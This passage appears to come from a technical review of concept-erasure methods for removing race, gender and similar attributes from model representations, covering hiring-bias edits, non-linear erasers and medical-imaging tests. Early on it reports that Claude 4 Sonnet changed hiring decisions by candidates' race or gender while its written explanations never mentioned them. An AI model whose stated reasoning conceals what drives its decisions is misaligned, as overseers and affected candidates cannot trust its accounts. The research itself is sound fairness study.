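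With short prompts, the instructions kept the racial gap below 2 points in four open models. When Karvonen and Marks added a real company's name and location and a description of its culture, the same instructions no longer kept the gap that small. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black over white candidates and, usually by less, women over men.

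Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

The internal edit has four steps:

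1. Run short synthetic prompts from an earlier study through the model and average h for each group, in every layer.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' averages along u.
4. At every token and in every layer, move h to that midpoint.

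The last step computes

h_new = h − Σ (u·h − b)u

where the sum runs over one direction for race and one for gender. Simply setting these components to zero, as some earlier methods did, badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

After the edit, gaps in the four open models were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit could not be tested on the commercial models because it requires access to a model's internal vectors. It also worked when résumés had no names but mentioned a historically Black college, although the directions came from prompts with explicit demographic signals. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral's score fell only from 79.9% to 79.8%, while the smaller Gemma-3 model's fell from 73.2% to 69.5%.

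This success didn't depend on perfect erasure. The formula makes the groups' averages equal only if u is parallel to the difference between them, and dividing by the standard deviations usually changes u's direction. If the averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, a difference of (−0.2, 0.4) remains, which a linear probe could still use. Karvonen and Marks were trying to remove the influence of race and gender on decisions, not every trace of them.

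The rest of the model also stays fixed, like the original profession classifier in the LEACE experiment. Further training on the edited vectors might bring back some of the bias, as refitting the classifier did there.

### Replications and objections

The main doubt about such edits is whether they carry over to new situations. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, learned a subspace for race from university admissions and applied it to hiring. In a small Gemma model, this cut their bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. Other transfers worked less well, and in Llama 3.2 the edits did not meaningfully reduce bias in new settings. Nguyen and Tan concluded that developers will probably need to tailor the edit to each kind of decision. Karvonen and Marks got better transfer with larger models and edits in every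 layer, but they too tested only a narrow range of hiring tasks, without detailed job descriptions.

Audits from 2026 give stronger evidence for the direction of the bias they found than for its size. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 paired postings each. Models from 2024 onwards showed either no racial gap or a gap of 0.37 to 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that, in a Japanese setting, five models favoured women even when the prompt told them to disregard name and gender, which supports the complaint about prompting.

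Edits that target only race and gender can also leave bias against other groups in place. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled candidates.

Some of the best recent evidence that erasure can partly reduce unfairness comes from chest X-rays. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase sex, race and age from the vectors of two image encoders, then trained new non-linear classifiers to diagnose disease. They measured how often the classifiers called sick patients healthy. With one encoder, this rate was 16.7 points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group before erasure, and 5.4 points higher after. With the other, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Erasure lowered diagnostic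 AUC by 0.01 to 0.02.

A benefit can remain after refitting, but it was uneven. With the first encoder, the rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest group's to 3.5 points above it. A non-linear probe could still identify sex almost perfectly from the second encoder's vectors.

In recent work on text, linear erasure has improved fairness less. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) applied SAL to Mistral-7B representations of data from four online forums. With gender as the protected attribute, the gap in true positive rates fell from 3.5 to 2.9 points on one forum, stayed at 15.2 on another and rose slightly on the other two.

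These results favour measuring fairness in a model's decisions, whatever method a developer uses to improve it. Some researchers object that such tests can miss biases that a model has but doesn't currently express. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, adapted Karvonen and Marks's hiring task for three smaller models. They found a direction in h for a person's expertise and showed that steering along it changed decisions. In the smallest model, steering one way raised the share of candidates hired from 50% to 75%, and steering the other way lowered it to 25%. Candidates' scores along this direction differed by race and gender, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly.

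Fuentes and Mueller argue that behavioural tests are necessary but may not be sufficient, since a new prompt or further training could turn the internal difference into a biased decision. Karvonen and Marks's results make this plausible, because adding a few details about a company produced a gap in models that had seemed fair. But steering shows only that a large push along the direction can change decisions, and the differences between groups are much smaller and may never do so. In one of the three models, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. An internal difference is therefore a good reason to test more prompts, but measuring it can't replace counting who gets an interview.

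## Guarding against non-linear and task-aware readers, 2022–2026

Karvonen and Marks edited a model that stayed fixed, but a vendor who receives edited vectors can train any model on them. Linear erasure can fail against such a vendor even when h is a single number. Suppose everyone in group A has h = 0, and each person in group B has h = 1 or h = −1 with equal chance. Both groups average 0, so h linearly guards z, and LEACE would leave every value unchanged. But |h| is 0 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B, which identifies the group. A neural network needs only two hidden units to compute it, since |h| = max(0, h) + max(0, −h).

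From 2022, researchers tried to make erasure also work against readers who apply non-linear models to h. They also began to account again for the task label y, which LEACE ignores and a reader may know.

### What a classifier's answers reveal

Log-linear models turn linear scores into probabilities, as logistic regression does. Ravfogel and colleagues say that h log-linearly guards z if no such model gains more than a tiny amount of information about z from h. They then ask whether the predictions of a linear classifier trained for y on a guarded h could reveal z.

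This can happen with three or more possible answers. In the example above, suppose a classifier gives three labels the scores −h, ½ and h and picks the label with the highest score. It picks the second label for everyone in group A, and the first or third for everyone in group B. Each score has the same average in both groups, so the leak comes from picking the highest one. Ravfogel and colleagues use four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane, with the same z in opposite quadrants. A linear classifier with four labels can identify the quadrant, which reveals z. They also prove a general version for data that straight boundaries divide into regions, each containing a single value of z.

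When there are only two possible answers, it can be proved that if no linear rule can guess z from h, nobody can guess z from the answer either, because the answer is the output of a linear rule applied to h. For two equally large groups, the resulting limit on the gap in acceptance rates is the one from Edwards and Storkey's work on adversaries, with H as the set of linear rules.

This guarantee requires that no linear rule can guess z accurately. Equal averages don't ensure this, as the first section showed. For the version of the theorem based on information instead of accuracy, Ravfogel and colleagues had to restrict the models to two possible output probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. R-LACE and LEACE guard against ordinary log-linear models, so they don't automatically meet either condition.

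Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT vectors of the biographies after erasing gender with R-LACE. Ordinary classifiers for 15 random pairs of professions revealed little about gender through their answers. The researchers then trained other classifiers solely to reveal gender through the labels they assigned. These recovered gender only partly with two labels, but perfectly with four to eight. Because the labels had nothing to do with professions, the experiment shows what a malicious vendor could do. Ordinary classifiers may leak much less.

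### Kernel adversaries

One way to handle non-linear readers is to give the eraser more features. In the example, h² averages 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so if it is added as a second feature, a linear eraser can remove the difference. Kernels, which the fair autoencoder of 2015 also used, do this with very long lists of features. The lists never have to be written out, because linear methods need only the inner products between people's lists.

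*Kernelized Concept Erasure* moves R-LACE's minimax game into the feature space of a non-linear kernel and removes one direction there. Computing the loss directly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues represented each example approximately with 1,024 numbers.

They then had to convert the edited features back into an ordinary h, since the rest of a model takes h as input. Removing the h² feature from a person with h = 1 leaves the features (1, 0), which no h can have, because the square of 1 is 1. They therefore trained a neural network to output vectors whose features came as close as possible to the edited ones.

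Experiments on GloVe word vectors used five kernels and two mixtures of them. Before erasure, classifiers using any of these kernels predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. When the attacker used the same kernel and settings as the eraser, average accuracy fell to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. The protection did not extend to other non-linear attackers. Against a polynomial eraser, a polynomial attacker was right 59% of the time if its settings matched the eraser's and 98% if they differed. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used.

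These results count strongly against the hope of Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues that one kernel would capture everything about gender. The edits did little harm to the embedding, as its correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell only from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396. But this is a limited success, since gender was still 97% predictable. Non-linear erasure also did no better than linear erasure on a standard test of stereotypes. The association of male and female names with science and art fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel, including the linear one.

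### Rate-distortion erasers and density matching

Other erasers train a neural network to edit h directly. FaRM (2022) and its kernel version KRaM (2023) use objectives from rate-distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to store data to a given precision. LEOPARD (2025) uses density matching, which trains the network to give every group the same distribution of h.

The rate-distortion methods hid z better than linear ones, but they also destroyed much of the other information in the vectors. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) compared several erasers on artificial three-dimensional vectors. FaRM and KRaM made the groups overlap, but they lost information because they squeezed all the vectors into a small region.

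The earlier erasers also failed to hide z fully on real text. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* reports tests on frozen BERT vectors with several non-linear attackers. With the best earlier eraser, an attacker could still predict gender in the biographies with accuracy 8 points higher than always guessing the majority class. For race in the tweets, the margin was 9 points on the sentiment data and 12 on the mention data. On GPT-2 vectors, FaRM and KRaM also reduced accuracy in predicting profession to near chance.

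### Obliviator and the cost of non-linear guarding

Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues introduced in that paper, penalises statistical dependence itself. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between functions of h and functions of z. For n people, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K contains the kernel value for every pair of vectors. L contains a 1 for every pair of people in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix H subtracts row and column averages. With a rich enough kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if h and z are independent.

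If two people from group A in the opening example have h = 0, and two from group B have h = 1 and h = −1, the linear kernel a·b gives an HSIC of exactly 0, while the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖a − b‖²) gives about 0.10. For two groups of equal size, HSIC is one eighth of the maximum mean discrepancy, the penalty used in the fair autoencoder of 2015. HSIC also works when z has many values or is continuous.

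Obliviator edits the vectors gradually, over several rounds of two steps each:

1. Train a neural network to turn the current vector, h_prev, into h_new by minimising HSIC(h_new, z) − τ₁·HSIC(h_new, h) − τ₂·HSIC(h_new, h_prev) − τ₃·HSIC(h_new, y). The constants τ set how much the method tries to preserve.
2. Find functions of h_new that covary strongly with h, h_prev and y but not with any function of z, and use their values as the input to the next round.

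The supervised version uses all four terms. The unsupervised version drops the last one, so it doesn't need task labels. The second step makes the remaining useful information easier for the next network to find, but doesn't remove anything more about z.

Obliviator reduced the accuracy of non-linear attackers to close to that of guessing the majority class on all three datasets. Because it works in rounds, Akbari and colleagues could plot how much task accuracy fell with each further reduction in leakage. Simai and colleagues later ran Obliviator on frozen BERT vectors of the biographies until gender accuracy was about 56%. Profession accuracy was then about 61% with the supervised version and 56% with the unsupervised one, compared with about 80% for a classifier trained on the original vectors.

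How much task accuracy is lost to erasure depends on the encoder. On vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, supervised Obliviator erased gender with only a mild drop in profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues therefore think the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real link between gender and profession. This is only partly right, because some loss is unavoidable with any encoder when the task label and the protected attribute are correlated in the data. The loss was larger on tweets with a stronger correlation between race and sentiment, and Akbari and colleagues attribute the increase to biased estimates of HSIC.

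### How much information perfect erasure can keep

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the smallest possible loss. If h_new is computed from h alone and is independent of z, then

I(h_new; h) ≤ H(h | z)

The left side is the information that h_new keeps about the original vector h. The right side is the uncertainty about h that remains once z is known. The bound holds because h_new contains no information about z, so it can only resolve uncertainty that would remain if z were known. The two sides are equal exactly when h_new and z together determine h.

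Suppose there are equally many women and men, everyone is a nurse or a surgeon, and h records only gender and profession. If half of each gender are nurses, there are four equally common vectors, so h contains two bits. An eraser can give all nurses one vector and all surgeons another, which keeps one bit, the most it can keep while removing all information about gender.

If half the women but only a tenth of the men were nurses, the same eraser would reveal gender, because most people with the nurse vector would be women. To hide gender completely, the eraser can give the nurse vector to a random four ninths of the male surgeons. Half of each gender then has it, but the eraser keeps only about 0.55 bits, below the limit of 0.73.

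The limit is reachable in the first case because the two groups' distributions differ only in which vectors they contain. Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that no eraser can reach it when the distributions differ in any other way. In that case, their method picks a common distribution and maps each group to it with as little added randomness as possible. Finding the best such map is NP-hard, so they use an approximation.

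Their guarantee assumes a finite number of possible vectors, with no vector occurring in more than one group. The assumption is defensible for a table of word vectors, because a language has a finite vocabulary. For other data, the method has to estimate each group's distribution from a sample, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. On GloVe vectors and OpenAI's embeddings of online comments, the method leaked less about z than FaRM and KRaM did and kept a similar amount of other information.

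Counting bits can also be misleading. If half of each gender are nurses and half are surgeons, an eraser could give one vector to female nurses and male surgeons, and another to male nurses and female surgeons. The edited vector keeps a full bit and hides gender, but it reveals a person's profession only to someone who already knows their gender.

### A decoder that is given z again

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues published a method that aims directly at the condition for reaching the limit. An encoder turns h into h_new, and a decoder receives h_new and z and tries to rebuild h. If its output is ĥ, the loss is

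L = mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · HSIC(h_new, z)

The loss doesn't include y, and there is no adversary. Simai and colleagues scale every h_new to length 1 before computing HSIC. Otherwise the encoder could lower the penalty by making the vectors small, because the kernel would then treat them all as near neighbours. They also argue against Obliviator's use of HSIC to measure how much information the vectors keep. Without normalisation, dividing all vectors by 1,000 loses no information but can bring their HSIC with the original vectors close to zero. Obliviator does normalise, but they point out that the vectors with the highest HSIC still don't necessarily keep the most information.

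The new method has the same basic design as the variational fair autoencoder of 2015, whose decoder also received z and whose kernel penalty is proportional to HSIC when z is binary. The new method starts from a trained language model's vectors instead of a person's recorded features. Simai and colleagues cite the earlier work and describe their contribution as the analysis of erasure rather than a new way to enforce independence.

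Their theorem assumes that h = f(u, z), where u stands for everything about the input apart from z. Different pairs of u and z always give different vectors, and u is independent of z. If the decoder rebuilds every h exactly and h_new is independent of z, then

I(h_new; h) = H(h | z) = H(u)

Because h_new is independent of z, the information it keeps about h equals H(h | z) − H(h | h_new, z), and exact reconstruction makes the second term zero. Once z is fixed, h and u determine each other, so H(h | z) equals H(u | z), which equals H(u) because u and z are independent. No classifier can predict z from h_new, and no function of h that is independent of z keeps more information about h.

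The independence assumption is strong. If half the women but only a tenth of the men are nurses, profession is part of u and depends on z, so no encoder can meet both conditions of the theorem without adding randomness. The biographies have many such imbalances. The theorem also doesn't rule out the scrambled vectors that pair female nurses with male surgeons. Simai and colleagues exclude these with a further assumption, which they need for steering. It holds if no two values of u are equally common. For example, if 40% of each gender are nurses, pairing them with the other gender's surgeons would make h_new depend on gender.

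To see what happens when u and z are dependent, they generated artificial data in which u had three numbers and z depended on the first to an adjustable degree. A neural network could not predict z from h_new at any level of dependence. As the dependence grew, the first number became gradually harder to recover, while the other two remained easy. A good eraser should behave this way, but the results on real data are much less tidy.

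On the biographies, the method kept far more information about profession than Obliviator did when gender could be predicted from both with the same accuracy. Always guessing the larger gender group gives a baseline accuracy of 53.7%.

| Encoder | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
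| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, the new method beats supervised Obliviator by 13 points without ever seeing a profession label. Much of Obliviator's drop in performance was therefore avoidable. The new method also trains faster. Its longest run on BERT took about 9 minutes, compared with about 25 for 15 rounds of unsupervised Obliviator.

Simai and colleagues used strong attackers, each a neural network with five hidden layers. They trained each attacker three times and kept its highest accuracy. They also trained each eraser five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use. Other attackers recovered little more information from the biographies, but on the mention tweets a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted race correctly 57.3% of the time, compared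 with 50.1% for guessing.

They also tested independence directly on the tweets by comparing HSIC with its values after randomly shuffling the race labels. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test always detected dependence in the original BERT vectors but never in the erased ones. With 5,000, it detected dependence in the erased vectors in 13 of 20 samples on the mention data and 10 of 20 on the sentiment data. So the finished eraser doesn't meet the theorem's independence condition, and an attacker with several thousand labelled vectors can detect what remains.

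### Steering with the same decoder

To steer, Simai and colleagues give the decoder h_new and a different value of z. They prove that, under the ideal conditions and the additional assumption about u, the decoder outputs exactly the vector that the same u would have produced with the new z.

They first changed female biographies to male ones in BERT and left the existing gender and profession classifiers unchanged. The gender classifier then predicted "male" 99.9% of the time, and profession accuracy was 78.2%. Simply shifting the group average, as in *Representation Surgery*, did almost as well on both measures, so an autoencoder offers little advantage for this purpose.

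It did better at removing traces of the original gender. On Llama 2 7B, a new attacker could predict a person's original gender from the steered vectors 63.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the untouched vectors and between 89% and 99% for three simpler steering methods. Profession accuracy fell from 56.2% to 49.5%, a larger drop than with any of the three simpler methods.

Text generation exposed a practical problem. Replacing the model's vector at every word lets small reconstruction errors build up. On Qwen2.5 7B, this raised perplexity, a measure of how surprising the untouched model finds the text, from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the vectors without changing z did similar damage, so steering itself was not to blame. Simai and colleagues therefore keep the original vector and add only the difference between two decoder outputs:

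h_steered = h + β · [decoder(h_new, new z) − decoder(h_new, old z)]

To reduce toxicity, they set the old z to "toxic" and the new z to "non-toxic" for every vector. The average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.163 to 0.074 at β = 1 and to 0.018 at β = 3. At β = 3, matching means and covariances gave the same toxicity but less fluent text, with a perplexity of 7.66 versus 6.86. At an intermediate setting, it gave slightly lower toxicity but again less fluent text.

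### Erasing z while keeping y

Neither LEACE nor the new autoencoder uses y, so when y and z are correlated, both methods may remove information that an employer or doctor needs to predict y. SPLINCE, a linear eraser that Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters introduced in 2025, is designed to preserve that information. It removes all covariance between h and z, as LEACE does, but also keeps the covariance between h and y unchanged. This is possible unless the two covariances point in the same direction.

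He and colleagues explain that, for a binary z, SPLINCE deletes the same direction as LEACE and differs only in where it moves the vectors. Linear classifiers retrained without regularisation on either version make identical predictions. SPLINCE can therefore help someone who keeps an existing classifier, but it offers little to a vendor who trains a new one.

In November 2026, He and colleagues proved that the difficulty comes from the aim itself. If y and z are associated and h must remain linearly useful for predicting y, z cannot be linearly hidden both across the whole population and among people with the same y. The first section's hiring example, in which 40% of the women and 60% of the men were qualified, shows why. If a linear score averages g₁ for qualified people of either gender and g₀ for unqualified people of either gender, the men's average is 0.2(g₁ − g₀) above the women's,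 because more of the men are qualified. Guarding gender across all applicants requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the score no longer separates qualified from unqualified people on average. This is the same conflict as the one between parity and equalized odds, with average scores in place of acceptance rates.

If a score computed from LEACE's vectors still separates qualified from unqualified people, it must therefore differ between equally qualified women and men. The difference could be, for instance, an extra 0.2(g₁ − g₀) in every woman's score. Someone who knows who is qualified can use this difference to infer gender.

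Non-linear erasure has the same problem. He et al. prove that if y and z are associated, and h_new is fully independent of z but still informative about y, then a reader who knows y can learn something about z from h_new. This can happen even when y and z are unrelated. For example, if y and z are independent fair coin tosses and h_new records only whether they match, then h_new is independent of z, but anyone who also knows y can work out z.

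### Task-conditional LEACE

When a hospital releases vectors for diagnosis, recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis y, so they may also learn whatever y implies about z. The hospital wants the vectors to reveal nothing else about z. Task-conditional LEACE, an eraser from He and colleagues, therefore removes the differences in average h between the groups of z separately within each value of y.

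The eraser comes from applying the ordinary LEACE formula to a concept with two components. For people with y = 0, the first component is z minus its average in that group, and for everyone else it is zero. The second component is defined the same way for people with y = 1. For binary y and z, the eraser removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires labels for y and z, but applying it to new vectors does not.

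They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of images with a tube, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

| | Original vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
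|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made a linear classifier much worse at diagnosing pneumothorax, and task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of that loss. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the two methods hid the presence of a chest tube about equally well. Much of the loss under LEACE came from lowering the scores of patients with tubes, which made a treated pneumothorax harder to detect than an untreated one.

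The last row shows that LEACE's vectors reveal something about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does, but a hospital that looked only at the third row might conclude the opposite. Somebody who knows only the diagnosis can predict the tube with an AUC of 0.886, while an attacker using LEACE's vectors without the diagnosis reaches 0.804. The usual test over all patients would also make task-conditional LEACE look like the leakier method, because it is designed to keep the association that the diagnosis implies.

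Only 170 of the images show a tube without a pneumothorax, so the eraser had few examples for estimating that group's average. A second test used celebrity photographs and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. Task-conditional LEACE clearly reduced the loss in linear accuracy for the most strongly associated third of pairs. For weakly associated pairs, it was no better than LEACE or very slightly worse. The improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the results did not support the hypothesis that He and colleagues had fixed in advance.

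Neither linear eraser stopped non-linear attackers. On the celebrity photographs, an attacker who knew y could still predict z with an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.90 after LEACE, depending on the encoder, and task-conditional LEACE lowered this by less than 0.01. He and colleagues advise anyone concerned about such attackers to restrict access to the vectors or use a non-linear eraser that works within each value of y, but they did not build such an eraser.
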